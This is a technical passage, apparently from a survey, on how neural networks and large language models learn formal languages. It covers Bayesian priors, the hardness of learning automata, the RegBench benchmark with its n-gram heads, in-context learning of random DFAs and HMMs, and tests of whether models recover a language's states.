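Hsu and colleagues claim only that the learner's predictions match the language more and more closely, not that it recovers the grammar behind the sentences. No program can compute the ideal predictor exactly, so any real learner has to approximate it. K also depends on the programming language. Switching to another general-purpose one changes K by at most a fixed amount, whatever the source, but that amount could be larger than all the data a child ever hears.

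### Does averaging make learning efficient?

The Bayes-optimal predictor has to average over every language in the prior. Akyürek and colleagues point out that nobody knows a general, efficient way to do this for their random automata. A good average score might still be easier to achieve than success on every target, because a learner could do badly on the hardest automata, though whether this helps depends on the prior.

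Averaging over a prior doesn't help with the 50-bit automaton whose last bit depends on a secret set of positions. There are 2⁴⁹ possible sets. If all are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal predictor loses at most 49 bits in total, while a model that ignores the secret set loses about 0.53 bits on every string and passes that total after 93 strings. But no known efficient learner can find the set, even if it only has to succeed for most sets. A learner that could find a typical secret set could be used to find any of them. We could choose a random set of positions ourselves and flip the last bit of every string that has an odd number of 1s in those positions. The strings would then follow a new secret set that is uniformly random, whatever the original was. Once the learner had found the new set, we could work out the original.

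In the encryption argument, people also choose their keys at random. If the prior were over automata with random keys, learning would be as hard on average as in the worst case.

Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) found a more favourable kind of average in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*. An adversary chooses all the transitions of an n-state automaton, but each state gets its label, + or −, from a fair coin flip. The learner watches the automaton read random bits and tries to predict the label of each state the automaton enters. The learner may instead answer "?", which sends the automaton back to its start state.

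The learner never sees which state the automaton is in, so it identifies states by what follows them. For each state it builds a tree showing the labels that appear after every possible sequence of the next d bits. Random labels make it unlikely that two states that behave differently have the same tree, because each new pair of states reached by following the same bits from both has an even chance of having different labels. A depth of d = 2 log₂(n²/δ) is enough to separate all states that behave differently, with probability at least 1 − δ over the labels. The learner answers "?" while it fills in a tree. Once complete, the tree either matches that of a known state or belongs to a new one.

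With probability at least 1 − δ over the labels, this learner never makes a wrong prediction, and its expected number of "?" answers grows no faster than (n⁵/δ²) log(n/δ), which is polynomial but large. For ten states and δ = 0.05, the formula for the tree's depth gives 22, and a full tree of that depth has more than eight million labels. Freund and colleagues also give an algorithm that works without returning to the start, and they credit Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin with implicitly solving the easier case in which the transitions are also random.

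Kontorovich tried to extend these results in *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (2009), but withdrew the paper after Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin found an error. All three then contributed to a paper on learners that use statistical queries. A statistical query gives the learner an estimate of how often labelled examples have some property, instead of the individual examples. *Lower Bounds on Learning Random Structures with Statistical Queries* (Angluin, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2010) proves that if the examples can come from any distribution, a polynomial number of these queries is not enough to predict random automata even slightly better than chance.

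Random input strings don't remove the difficulty by themselves either. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) proved that DFAs are hard to learn from uniformly random strings. Their proof assumes that certain very simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from random.

| Automaton | Input strings | Efficient learning from labelled strings |
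|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Any distribution | Impossible if RSA is secure (Kearns and Valiant) |
| Worst case | Uniformly random | Impossible under the assumption about simple functions (Daniely and Vardi) |
| Random | Any distribution | Impossible with statistical queries (Angluin and colleagues) |
| Worst-case transitions, random labels | Random walk | Possible for nearly all labels (Freund and colleagues) |

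The positive result in the last row needs randomness in both the automaton and the input. Akyürek and colleagues use both. They also choose each state's legal symbols at random, which could help a learner tell states apart, much as random labels do. But none of these theorems covers next-token prediction for their prior.

### Who chooses the prior?

A learner's average score depends on the prior, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose learner A predicts common languages perfectly but has an average error of 0.5 on a rarer kind, while learner B has an error of 0.1 on every language. If the rarer kind makes up 10% of the prior, A's average error is 0.05 and it beats B. If the rarer kind makes up 40%, A's average error is 0.2 and it loses. An experimenter could therefore favor A by choosing the first prior.

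Worst-case criteria also depend on the choice of family, and a small change to the family can reverse the result, as adding L∞ to the initial-segment family does. Adding L∞ to a prior with probability 0.001 changes any learner's average total variation distance by at most 0.001. The average is therefore less sensitive to unusual languages, which is useful if they are only of theoretical interest but a problem if somebody cares about them.

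The Bayes-optimal predictor does well even on rare languages, because the limit of log₂(1/p) bits on its total excess loss applies to each target separately. For a language with a prior probability of one in a billion, the limit is about 30 bits. A badly chosen prior also does little harm. If it gives a language a thousandth of the probability it should have, the limit for that language rises by only about 10 bits.

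A trained neural network has no such guarantee. If it trains on a million languages drawn from the prior, a language with a prior probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of being among them. The network may then do badly on that language forever, and its average score won't show this. Experimenters can partly solve the problem by reporting separate scores for different kinds of language and by testing models on languages from outside the prior.

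### Learning from a handful of strings

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a learner with a simplicity prior and tested it on 74 formal languages. Its hypotheses are programs made from basic operations such as joining strings, tossing a biased coin and calling a function again. Programs with more operations have lower prior probability. The learner receives only positive examples, drawn at random, and searches for programs with high probability given those examples.

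The learner often needed fewer than ten strings. For the language of abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, which is not context-free, it scored almost perfectly after about ten strings. A learner that only memorised its examples needed about 100,000 to do as well.

The learner learned L∞ more easily than L₃. A program for L∞ can toss a coin to decide whether to add another a, while a program for L₃ has to specify where to stop. This learner therefore starts with the infinite language and abandons it if longer strings don't appear, whereas a cautious learner in Gold's setting starts with the finite one.

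The choice of operations also made some languages very hard to learn. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had difficulty with the language of all strings that have equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, because its operations can't express that rule briefly. They suggest that an operation for scrambling strings might have made the language easier to learn.

In *Another model not for the learning of language*, Kodner, Caplan and Charles Yang (not Yuan Yang, who built the learner) criticised the scoring. The scores for the simple languages depend only on the 25 most probable strings, so a grammar could score well while being badly wrong about the rest. Kodner and colleagues showed that a model that looks only at short sequences of symbols also scores well on several of the languages. They also complained that the test reuses the training data. This complaint is weaker when there are few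 examples, because a learner that has seen ten strings and gets the top 25 right must have generalised to at least 15 new ones. In their *Reply to Kodner et al*, Piantadosi and Yuan Yang object that the critics misdescribed the model, which never converts its programs into probabilistic context-free grammars. That correction doesn't change the fact that the scores don't measure what the learner would do with rare strings.

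Searching through programs is slow, and the learner took between a minute and seven days per language. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a neural network the same preferences. They defined a similar prior, which favours languages with short descriptions, and drew 25,000 languages from it. They then used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings, tested the copy on others, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

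They then trained the network on 56 of Yang and Piantadosi's test languages. It needed nearly as few examples as the program-searching learner and took at most five minutes per language. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the program-searching learner.

These results show that practice on languages from a prior can make a network learn similar languages quickly, but not that the network has acquired the prior itself. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) argued that a starting point for training acts like a prior over the network's weights, since a short period of training can't move the weights very far. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) objects that a single starting point is not a distribution over hypotheses, and that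 the network's later training includes no term for a prior. An experiment in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that the network acquires the prior. Practice on one formal language could help a network as much as practice on 5,000, provided that the language encouraged it to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter, even though a network that has seen only one language can't have learned how common different languages are.

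### Predicting Wikipedia after training on no real text

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (October 2026) tested whether a prior over artificial languages could prepare a model for real ones. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM) is a 300-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads and predicts bytes, which can take 256 values. They trained it on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data and no natural language. Every training sequence came from a new artificial language, so the model could do well only by working out each language from its sequence.

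Each artificial language is a small random network that generates bytes as follows:

1. The network has between 8 and 32 nodes, and each node holds a number between −1 and 1.
2. At each step, a node computes a new number from the numbers in a few other nodes, plus a little random noise. The formula is random too and may be, for example, a polynomial or a decision tree.
3. Most nodes change at every step, but some change only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to 64. These slow nodes create connections between distant parts of the sequence.
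4. The first eight nodes each supply one bit, depending on which half of the range their number is in. Together the eight bits form the next byte.

The other nodes stay hidden, so a predictor has to infer their state from earlier bytes, much as it would infer the state of a probabilistic automaton. Training minimises the average log loss over this prior, and the Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible loss. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich therefore describe PFLM as an approximation to that predictor.

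They then gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, without changing its weights. Guessing uniformly among all possible bytes gives a loss of eight bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, PFLM's loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. These figures don't rank the languages by difficulty, because a character takes about one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in the other four.

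PFLM also did better than two standard compression programs, gzip and PPMd, on every other kind of data they tried:

| Data | gzip (bits per byte) | PPMd (bits per byte) | PFLM (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Proteins | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

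The limit of log₂(1/p) bits doesn't explain these results, because Wikipedia didn't come from any language in the prior. The noise gives every finite text a positive probability, but this doesn't guarantee good predictions. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can do well on text from outside the prior it trained on, which partly answers the objection that an average score depends on the experimenter's choice of prior.

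However, the prior was not entirely independent of real text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose its settings for training by checking how well the resulting models predicted natural language. This gave the model very little direct information, since even a choice among 1,000 settings conveys only about 10 bits. But it selected a prior that works for human languages, and one chosen without this check might have worked less well. They also acknowledge that PFLM still predicts Wikipedia text less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens.

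The choice of prior matters most for sequences with a short rule that is hard to detect. After a million symbols, PFLM needed only 0.04 bits per symbol for the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, where each term depends on the number of pairs of adjacent 1s in its position written in binary. It still needed a full bit per digit for the binary digits of π, which is no better than guessing. A short program can compute π, so Solomonoff's ideal predictor would eventually predict its digits almost perfectly.

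## How are sequence models tested by this criterion?

Akyürek and colleagues applied the next-token criterion in January 2024 with a benchmark called RegBench. A neural network trains on strings from many random languages and then, with its weights fixed, has to predict strings from languages it was not trained on. They call this in-context language learning. The networks were small and trained only on RegBench. Other researchers have since given similar tests to large language models without first training them on the task.

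### How RegBench makes its languages

A program constructs each language from a random automaton:

1. It chooses between 4 and 12 states, and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols from a shared set of 18.
2. It gives each state between one and four outgoing transitions. Each has a different symbol and leads to a different state, never back to the same one. All other symbols are illegal in that state.
3. It merges any states that behave identically.
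4. It gives all the legal symbols in a state the same probability.

The program then draws 10 to 20 strings from the automaton, each 1 to 50 symbols long, and joins them with separators to make one problem. On average a problem has 15 strings of about 25 symbols, or 382 symbols in total. Every problem has its own automaton, and no automaton appears in both the training and test problems.

These steps define the fixed prior. A typical automaton has eight states and about 20 transitions, so a problem of average length contains each transition about 19 times. The task is difficult because the network receives only the symbols and has to infer the state. The equal probabilities make it easier, because the set of legal next symbols determines the whole next-token distribution.

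### Accuracy and distance

RegBench scores a network in two ways. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the network's most likely next symbol is legal. The other score is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-token distributions, averaged over all positions.

Suppose the automaton is in a state where a, b and c are legal, so each has probability 1/3, and d is illegal. If a network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its most likely symbol is a, which is legal, so the prediction counts as correct. The distance is

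1/2 × (|0.5 − 1/3| + |0.3 − 1/3| + |0.1 − 1/3| + |0.1 − 0|) ≈ 0.27.

Two other predictions show how far the scores can diverge:

| Prediction | a | b | c | d | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Certain of a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Slightly prefers d | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

A predictor that always puts all its probability on one legal symbol has perfect accuracy. Its distance is 0 in a state with one legal symbol, 1/2 with two, 2/3 with three and 3/4 with four. If these four kinds of state are equally common, its average distance is 0.48, a poor score. The third prediction is almost as close to the truth as the first but scores zero for accuracy.

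### Ten architectures and two older methods

Akyürek and colleagues compared ten kinds of neural network. Each layer of a transformer can draw selectively on any of the earlier positions. RetNet and the Linear Transformer use a version of this mechanism that needs less computation. Four recurrent networks (LSTM, RWKV, GLA and Mamba) summarise the earlier symbols in a fixed-size memory, which they update after each symbol. The remaining three (S4, H3 and Hyena) use convolutions, which combine earlier symbols, weighting each according to how far back it is.

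For comparison, they tried two methods that use only the strings in the current problem. An n-gram model takes the last n − 1 symbols, finds earlier places in the problem where the same symbols occurred, and counts what came next. If there are none, it tries a shorter sequence.

The Baum–Welch algorithm instead tries to reconstruct the source as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. It starts with a guess at the probabilities, estimates which states produced the observed symbols, adjusts the probabilities to fit, and repeats. Akyürek and colleagues gave it 144 hidden states, one for every pair of states in a 12-state automaton. They also built in the facts that RegBench's automata always start in the same state and never stay in a state for two steps in a row.

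Transformers did best on both scores, with training sets of 150 to 40,000 problems. Most of the other networks did worse than the n-gram and Baum–Welch methods unless they had a very large training set. Associative recall, an older test in which a network must remember which items were paired, barely distinguishes the architectures. With 5,000 training examples, every network except S4 learned it.

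No architecture did well on RegBench with only one layer. Transformers kept improving as Akyürek and colleagues added layers, while the other networks began to overfit, fitting their training problems better without improving on new ones.

### What the transformers compute

To find out how transformers make their predictions, Akyürek and colleagues examined one with eight layers and one attention head per layer. An attention head selects which earlier positions to draw on. In the second and third layers, the head selects the previous symbol, so every position ends up with information about the two symbols before it. The head in the fifth layer then selects the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols.

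Suppose a problem contains abc and later abd, and the current string ends in ab. The head attends to the c and the d, which are both reasonable predictions. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. Researchers had already found a simpler version in language models, called the induction head, which matches only one symbol. Both need an earlier layer to record what came before each position, which helps explain why one layer was not enough.

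Matching two symbols works well because of how RegBench makes its automata. In an automaton with eight states and eleven symbols, the latest symbol fits two or three transitions on average, but the latest two symbols usually fit only one path and so reveal the state. Matching two symbols works less well in an automaton with twelve states and four symbols, where each symbol appears on seven or eight transitions.

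Akyürek and colleagues also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of other methods. One of these was a small neural network that saw only the n-gram frequencies for the last two symbols, the last symbol and no symbols at all, and learned how to combine them. The average distances from the transformer's predictions were:

| Compared with | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
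| Learned combination of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| True distribution | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were thus closer to those of a simple counting method than to the truth. A transformer with only two layers was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25). Similar predictions don't prove that two methods work the same way, but the attention patterns and internal activations also suggest that the transformers use n-grams. Akyürek and colleagues could recover the frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences more accurately from the transformers' activations than from those of other networks.

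The distance of 0.36 from the truth covers only the first 100 symbols of each problem, which contain about four strings. Over whole problems, the reported distance is 0.203 for a transformer with the same amount of training. Every predictor does badly at first. Before seeing any symbols, even the Bayes-optimal predictor must give each of the 18 possible symbols the same probability, which is 0.83 from the truth if three symbols are legal. Since nobody knows an efficient way to compute the Bayes-optimal predictions for the rest of the problem, we can't tell how much of the 0.203 a better learner could avoid.

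### Adding n-gram heads to other networks

If n-gram matching explains the transformers' lead, other networks should improve when they can do it too. Akyürek and colleagues tested this by adding layers with ready-made n-gram heads. These heads always attend equally to every symbol that followed an earlier match, and the network only learns how to use the information. The improvement was large for GLA, one of the recurrent networks:

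| Network, trained on 2,500 problems | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLA | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| GLA with a head that matches one symbol | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| GLA with heads that match one and two symbols | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| GLA with heads that match one, two and three symbols | 0.207 | 94.6% |
| Transformer without added heads | 0.203 | 92.6% |

With all three heads, GLA was more accurate than the transformer, although its distance from the true distribution was still slightly greater. RetNet's distance also fell, from 0.392 to 0.217.

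The heads also helped with natural text. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks with 340 million parameters on seven billion tokens of text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Network | RegBench distance without added heads | Text perplexity without added heads | Text perplexity with added heads |
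|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 0.624 | 15.65 | 15.24 |
| RetNet | 0.392 | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| Transformer | 0.203 | 16.96 | 15.82 |

The transformer improved the most, by 6.7%, or about 0.1 bits per token. Its two bundles of heads replaced ordinary layers, so the gain didn't come from making the network larger. This suggests that transformers of this size, when trained on text alone, don't learn to match n-grams as well as they could.

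But without the added heads, the three networks rank in the opposite order on natural text, where GLA, the worst of the three on RegBench, was the best. The comparison is not exact, because the text experiments used larger networks and a newer version of the transformer. Still, a good RegBench score doesn't guarantee that an architecture will model natural text better. RegBench was more useful here for finding a missing mechanism than for choosing between architectures.

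Researchers still use RegBench to compare new designs. A model can have perfect accuracy on it while ignoring most of the legal symbols. *ZeroS* (2026), which proposes a form of attention that needs less computation, therefore goes too far in treating accuracy as a direct measure of how faithfully a model has internalized a language's structure.

### Large language models and three-state automata

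Large language models haven't trained on RegBench's prior, so giving them random languages tests whether their general training has taught them to learn new ones. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, gave 25 models random DFAs with three states and three symbols. They used two tasks:

- **Completion:** the model sees 30 valid strings of ten symbols and the first five symbols of a new string. It has to add between one and five symbols to make the string valid.
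- **Labelling:** the model sees a sequence of 30 symbols. After each of the first 29, a 1 or a 0 shows whether the string so far is valid. The model has to supply the last label. For the language of strings without bb, for example, the labels for ababba would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Simple n-gram models beat every language model on both tasks:

| Method | Completion | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state DFAs | 100% | 96.4% |
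| 6-gram model | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 4-gram model | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| 2-gram model | 83.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 88.7% |

The language models' scores are for the better of two basic prompts, neither of which mentioned automata. On the completion task, GPT-3.5 Chat gave too many invalid answers to get a score, and the other 24 models all scored below even the 2-gram model. Much smaller transformers can learn RegBench's larger automata after training on similar problems, so these results don't show a limitation of transformers in general.

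GPT-5 did far better at labelling when the prompt explained that the labels came from a three-state DFA and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its score rose to 96.7%, about the same as searching through every possible machine. The explanation gave GPT-5 something like the prior, so it probably struggled with the basic prompt mainly because it lacked information about what kind of rule to look for. The same explanation didn't help with completion, where GPT-5 scored 66.0%. Its completion score was higher, at 87.5%, when Gupta and colleagues presented the automaton as a puzzle about a house with red and green rooms.

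One example shows which cases were hard for the models. Let a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and call a string valid if its sum is divisible by three. Adding an a never changes the label, and adding b or c to a valid string always makes it invalid. These two rules cover 5/9 of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.5% of them right with the room puzzle. In the other cases, the string is already invalid and the next symbol is b or c. The answer depends on whether the sum so far leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by three, which the previous label doesn't show. Claude got only 43.8% of these right, slightly below chance, while the 6-gram model got 60.7%.

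Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but have no general theory of language. This conclusion is too broad, because GPT-5 succeeded with a better prompt. They tested GPT-5 on only 30 automata, and they used a version from August 2025, so the results may not apply to newer models.

### Long samples from hidden Markov models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) got much better results from open models in the Qwen and Llama families. They tested 234 kinds of hidden Markov model, with up to 64 hidden states and 64 possible symbols, and drew 4,096 sequences from each. The language models predicted the next symbol after seeing 4 to 2,048 symbols.

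With enough context, the models' accuracy often approached that of the Viterbi algorithm, which is given the true probabilities and finds the most likely sequence of hidden states. Dai and colleagues treat Viterbi's accuracy as the theoretical optimum, but a predictor that considers every possible sequence of states can sometimes do better. Suppose the most likely sequence has probability 0.4 and leads to an a, while two others have probability 0.3 each and lead to a b. Viterbi predicts a, although b has probability 0.6.

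Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the models had learned the probabilities, so Dai and colleagues also measured the Hellinger distance between the predicted and true distributions. Like total variation distance, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones. This distance also shrank as the models saw more symbols, so the experiment comes close to the criterion of Akyürek and colleagues. In the comparisons Dai and colleagues report, the language models learned faster and more reliably than Baum–Welch, n-gram models and small neural networks trained on the same sequence.

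The language models came close to the optimum when the source was fairly predictable and the influence of its starting state faded quickly. When the source was very random or that influence faded slowly, the models needed much more context or never came close. Dai and colleagues controlled the rate of fading with the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, a number between 0 and 1. The starting state's influence shrinks by roughly this factor at each step. If the factor is 0.5, only about 0.1% of the influence remains after ten steps. If it is 0.99, about 90% remains, and it takes 459 steps to fall below 1%.

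These findings are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues. A labelling problem has only 30 symbols, while Dai and colleagues gave the models up to 2,048. In the divisibility example, changing a single early symbol also changes the remainder at every later step. In sources where the influence of early symbols fades quickly, the last few symbols contain nearly all the useful information. Dai and colleagues found that even a predictor with a short memory could come close to Viterbi on such sources if it knew the true probabilities.

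### Telling valid strings from invalid ones

In some recent tests, models classify strings, as in PAC learning. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Eight of the tasks required a yes-or-no answer. Since 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%.

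With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at recognising strings that contain abcabb, but only 63% at checking whether a series of moves solves a maze. A finite automaton can do either task. The models averaged 61% at checking whether one string is the reverse of another, which requires more memory than a finite automaton has. They averaged 16% at calculating the balance in a vending machine, the only task that wasn't a yes-or-no question.

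Many of the best prompts contained more than examples. For abcabb, the best prompt also described the automaton, so the 94% doesn't show that the models could learn the rule from examples alone. With examples and no instructions, average accuracy across tasks and numbers of examples ranged from 28% to 50%, depending on the model. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which lowered these figures. Older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on half the tasks, but they trained on 2,000 examples, at least twenty times as many as the models were given.

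Accuracy also fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning. This conclusion relies on a version of PAC learning in which the learner must also succeed on test distributions other than the one it learned from. That is much stricter than Valiant's definition, in which the examples and test come from the same distribution, although de Wynter presents it as a rewording. The learner that needs only 60 examples for the initial-segment family would fail the stricter test if its examples were all short and the test strings were long. The drop in accuracy is a practical weakness, but it doesn't show that the models fail Valiant's criterion.

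Researchers can also test a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to valid and invalid strings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, with context-free languages and 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They made invalid strings by changing, adding or removing one symbol in valid ones, then compared each model's average loss per token on the two kinds of string. Their score is the chance that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

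With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, brought every model above 0.99 after about 512 examples. It also did better than prompting in most models given the same number of examples.

The choice of symbols mattered too. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammars with digits, with Latin letters and with tokens that rarely occur in training data. Given examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B did worst with the rare tokens. Renaming the symbols doesn't change the structure of a formal language, so a learner that relied only on that structure would do equally well with all three. This problem doesn't arise in RegBench, because its networks train on many random alphabets drawn from the same 18 symbols.

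Ghosh and colleagues argue that measuring a model's loss on valid strings alone can be misleading. As they gave Mistral-7B more examples, its loss fell on valid strings but also on strings with one error. RegBench is less open to this objection because it compares each prediction with the true distribution, so any probability on an illegal symbol increases the distance.

Their own test has the opposite weakness, because it ignores whether the probabilities of valid strings are right. Suppose the source is the original two-state automaton for strings without bb, and a model has learned the version with probabilities 1/10, 8/10 and 1/10 in Start. The model still separates valid from invalid strings perfectly and scores 1, but its next-token distribution in Start is 0.55 away from the true one.

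## Does accurate next-token prediction show that a model has learned the language?

On RegBench, transformers score well largely by matching short sequences of symbols, so a good score may not show that they have learned the language. Perfect predictions would show that they have. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider languages in which every prefix of a valid string is also valid, as with unfinished games or routes. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid prefix, it generates exactly the strings of the language, because any invalid string contains a first illegal token, which the model would not allow.

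A model whose predictions are nearly perfect, or perfect only on typical strings, can get an excellent average score on a next-token test and still generate a very different language. The test covers only the prefixes it includes, and a good average can hide a failure at the one position that matters, as with the 50-bit automaton.

### Prefixes with different futures

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, describes what a learner has to remember about a prefix. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into strings of the language. According to the theorem, a language is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA.

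Prefixes with different futures must lead to different states, as in the table that L* builds, so the DFA needs at least one state per class. One state per class is also enough, because adding the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes gives two equivalent prefixes. The language of strings without bb has three classes, which match the states Start, After-b and Trap. The language of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on has infinitely many classes, because each additional a changes how many b's must follow, so it isn't regular.

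Two states may differ only in what they allow many symbols later, and a test of the next symbol alone won't separate them. Consider the strings of four a's and b's in which the last symbol is the same as the first:

| Prefix | Legal next symbols | Continuations that complete the string |
|---|---|---|
| a | a or b | aaa, aba, baa, bba |
| b | a or b | aab, abb, bab, bbb |

No continuation completes both prefixes, so they lead to different states, but either symbol can come next after each. Suppose the eight valid strings are equally likely and a model ignores the first symbol. Its predictions are exactly right except at the fourth symbol, where it gives a and b equal probabilities although only one is legal. The total variation distance is 1/2 for that prediction and 0 for the other four, which include the end of the string, so the average is only 0.1. Yet half of the strings the model generates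 are invalid.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, based on the game Connect 4. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A model that always picks a column at random has no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 disks, no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible positions, so every move the model can make in those positions is legal.

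### Testing states instead of single tokens

Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that go beyond the next token. The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct. Because neural models give every string some probability, a continuation counts as accepted only if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

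The model that ignores the first symbol would score perfectly on compression, since it treats equivalent prefixes alike, but its recall would be zero. A model that treated every prefix as a separate case could have high recall but score poorly on compression.

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on a larger scale by training transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point and a destination, followed by the compass direction of every move. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street, and a third on random walks.

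| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next move is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of moves | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of moves | 8% | 3% | 100% |
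| Valid routes, detour at 75% of moves | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The figures in the top row are rounded, and no model was quite perfect. To create a detour, the researchers replaced the model's move with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination in time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time but nearly always failed when one move in ten was a detour.

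This is partly because the model was trained on shortest routes, which contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. A detour takes the model outside its training distribution, and a good average score on that distribution doesn't guarantee accurate predictions elsewhere. But a learner that had worked out the street map would still have found a valid route.

The same tests separated two older models that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on tournament games and the other on randomly generated games. The two looked similar on next-token tests, but only the model trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and only that model continued to play legally after forced moves. Large language models of the time also had trouble with the tests. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle involving three people, but scored 0.21 on compression and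 0.56 on recall.

### What the models have learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained model carries over to new tasks. They randomly labelled each state of a known system 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labelled sequences, and checked its answers on other sequences. A model whose learning relied on the true states would give the same answer for sequences that lead to the same state, and often different answers for sequences that lead to different states.

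One of their systems is a walk along a line of five positions, with the moves left, right and stay. Left is illegal at position 1, right is illegal at position 5, and every other move is legal. Positions 2 and 4 therefore have the same legal next moves, but two moves to the right are legal from position 2 and not from position 4. The move that a transformer gave the highest probability was legal 100% of the time. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equivalent sequences alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

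All the tested models were more likely to confuse two states if they had the same legal next moves. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct Othello boards often produced a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the true one. We might expect this from next-token training, because the difference between two such states matters only for later predictions, and a transformer can recover it then by looking back at the earlier symbols.

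*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) proposes training models to predict several future tokens at once. In the four-symbol language, a model trained to predict three symbols ahead would need to use the first symbol immediately.

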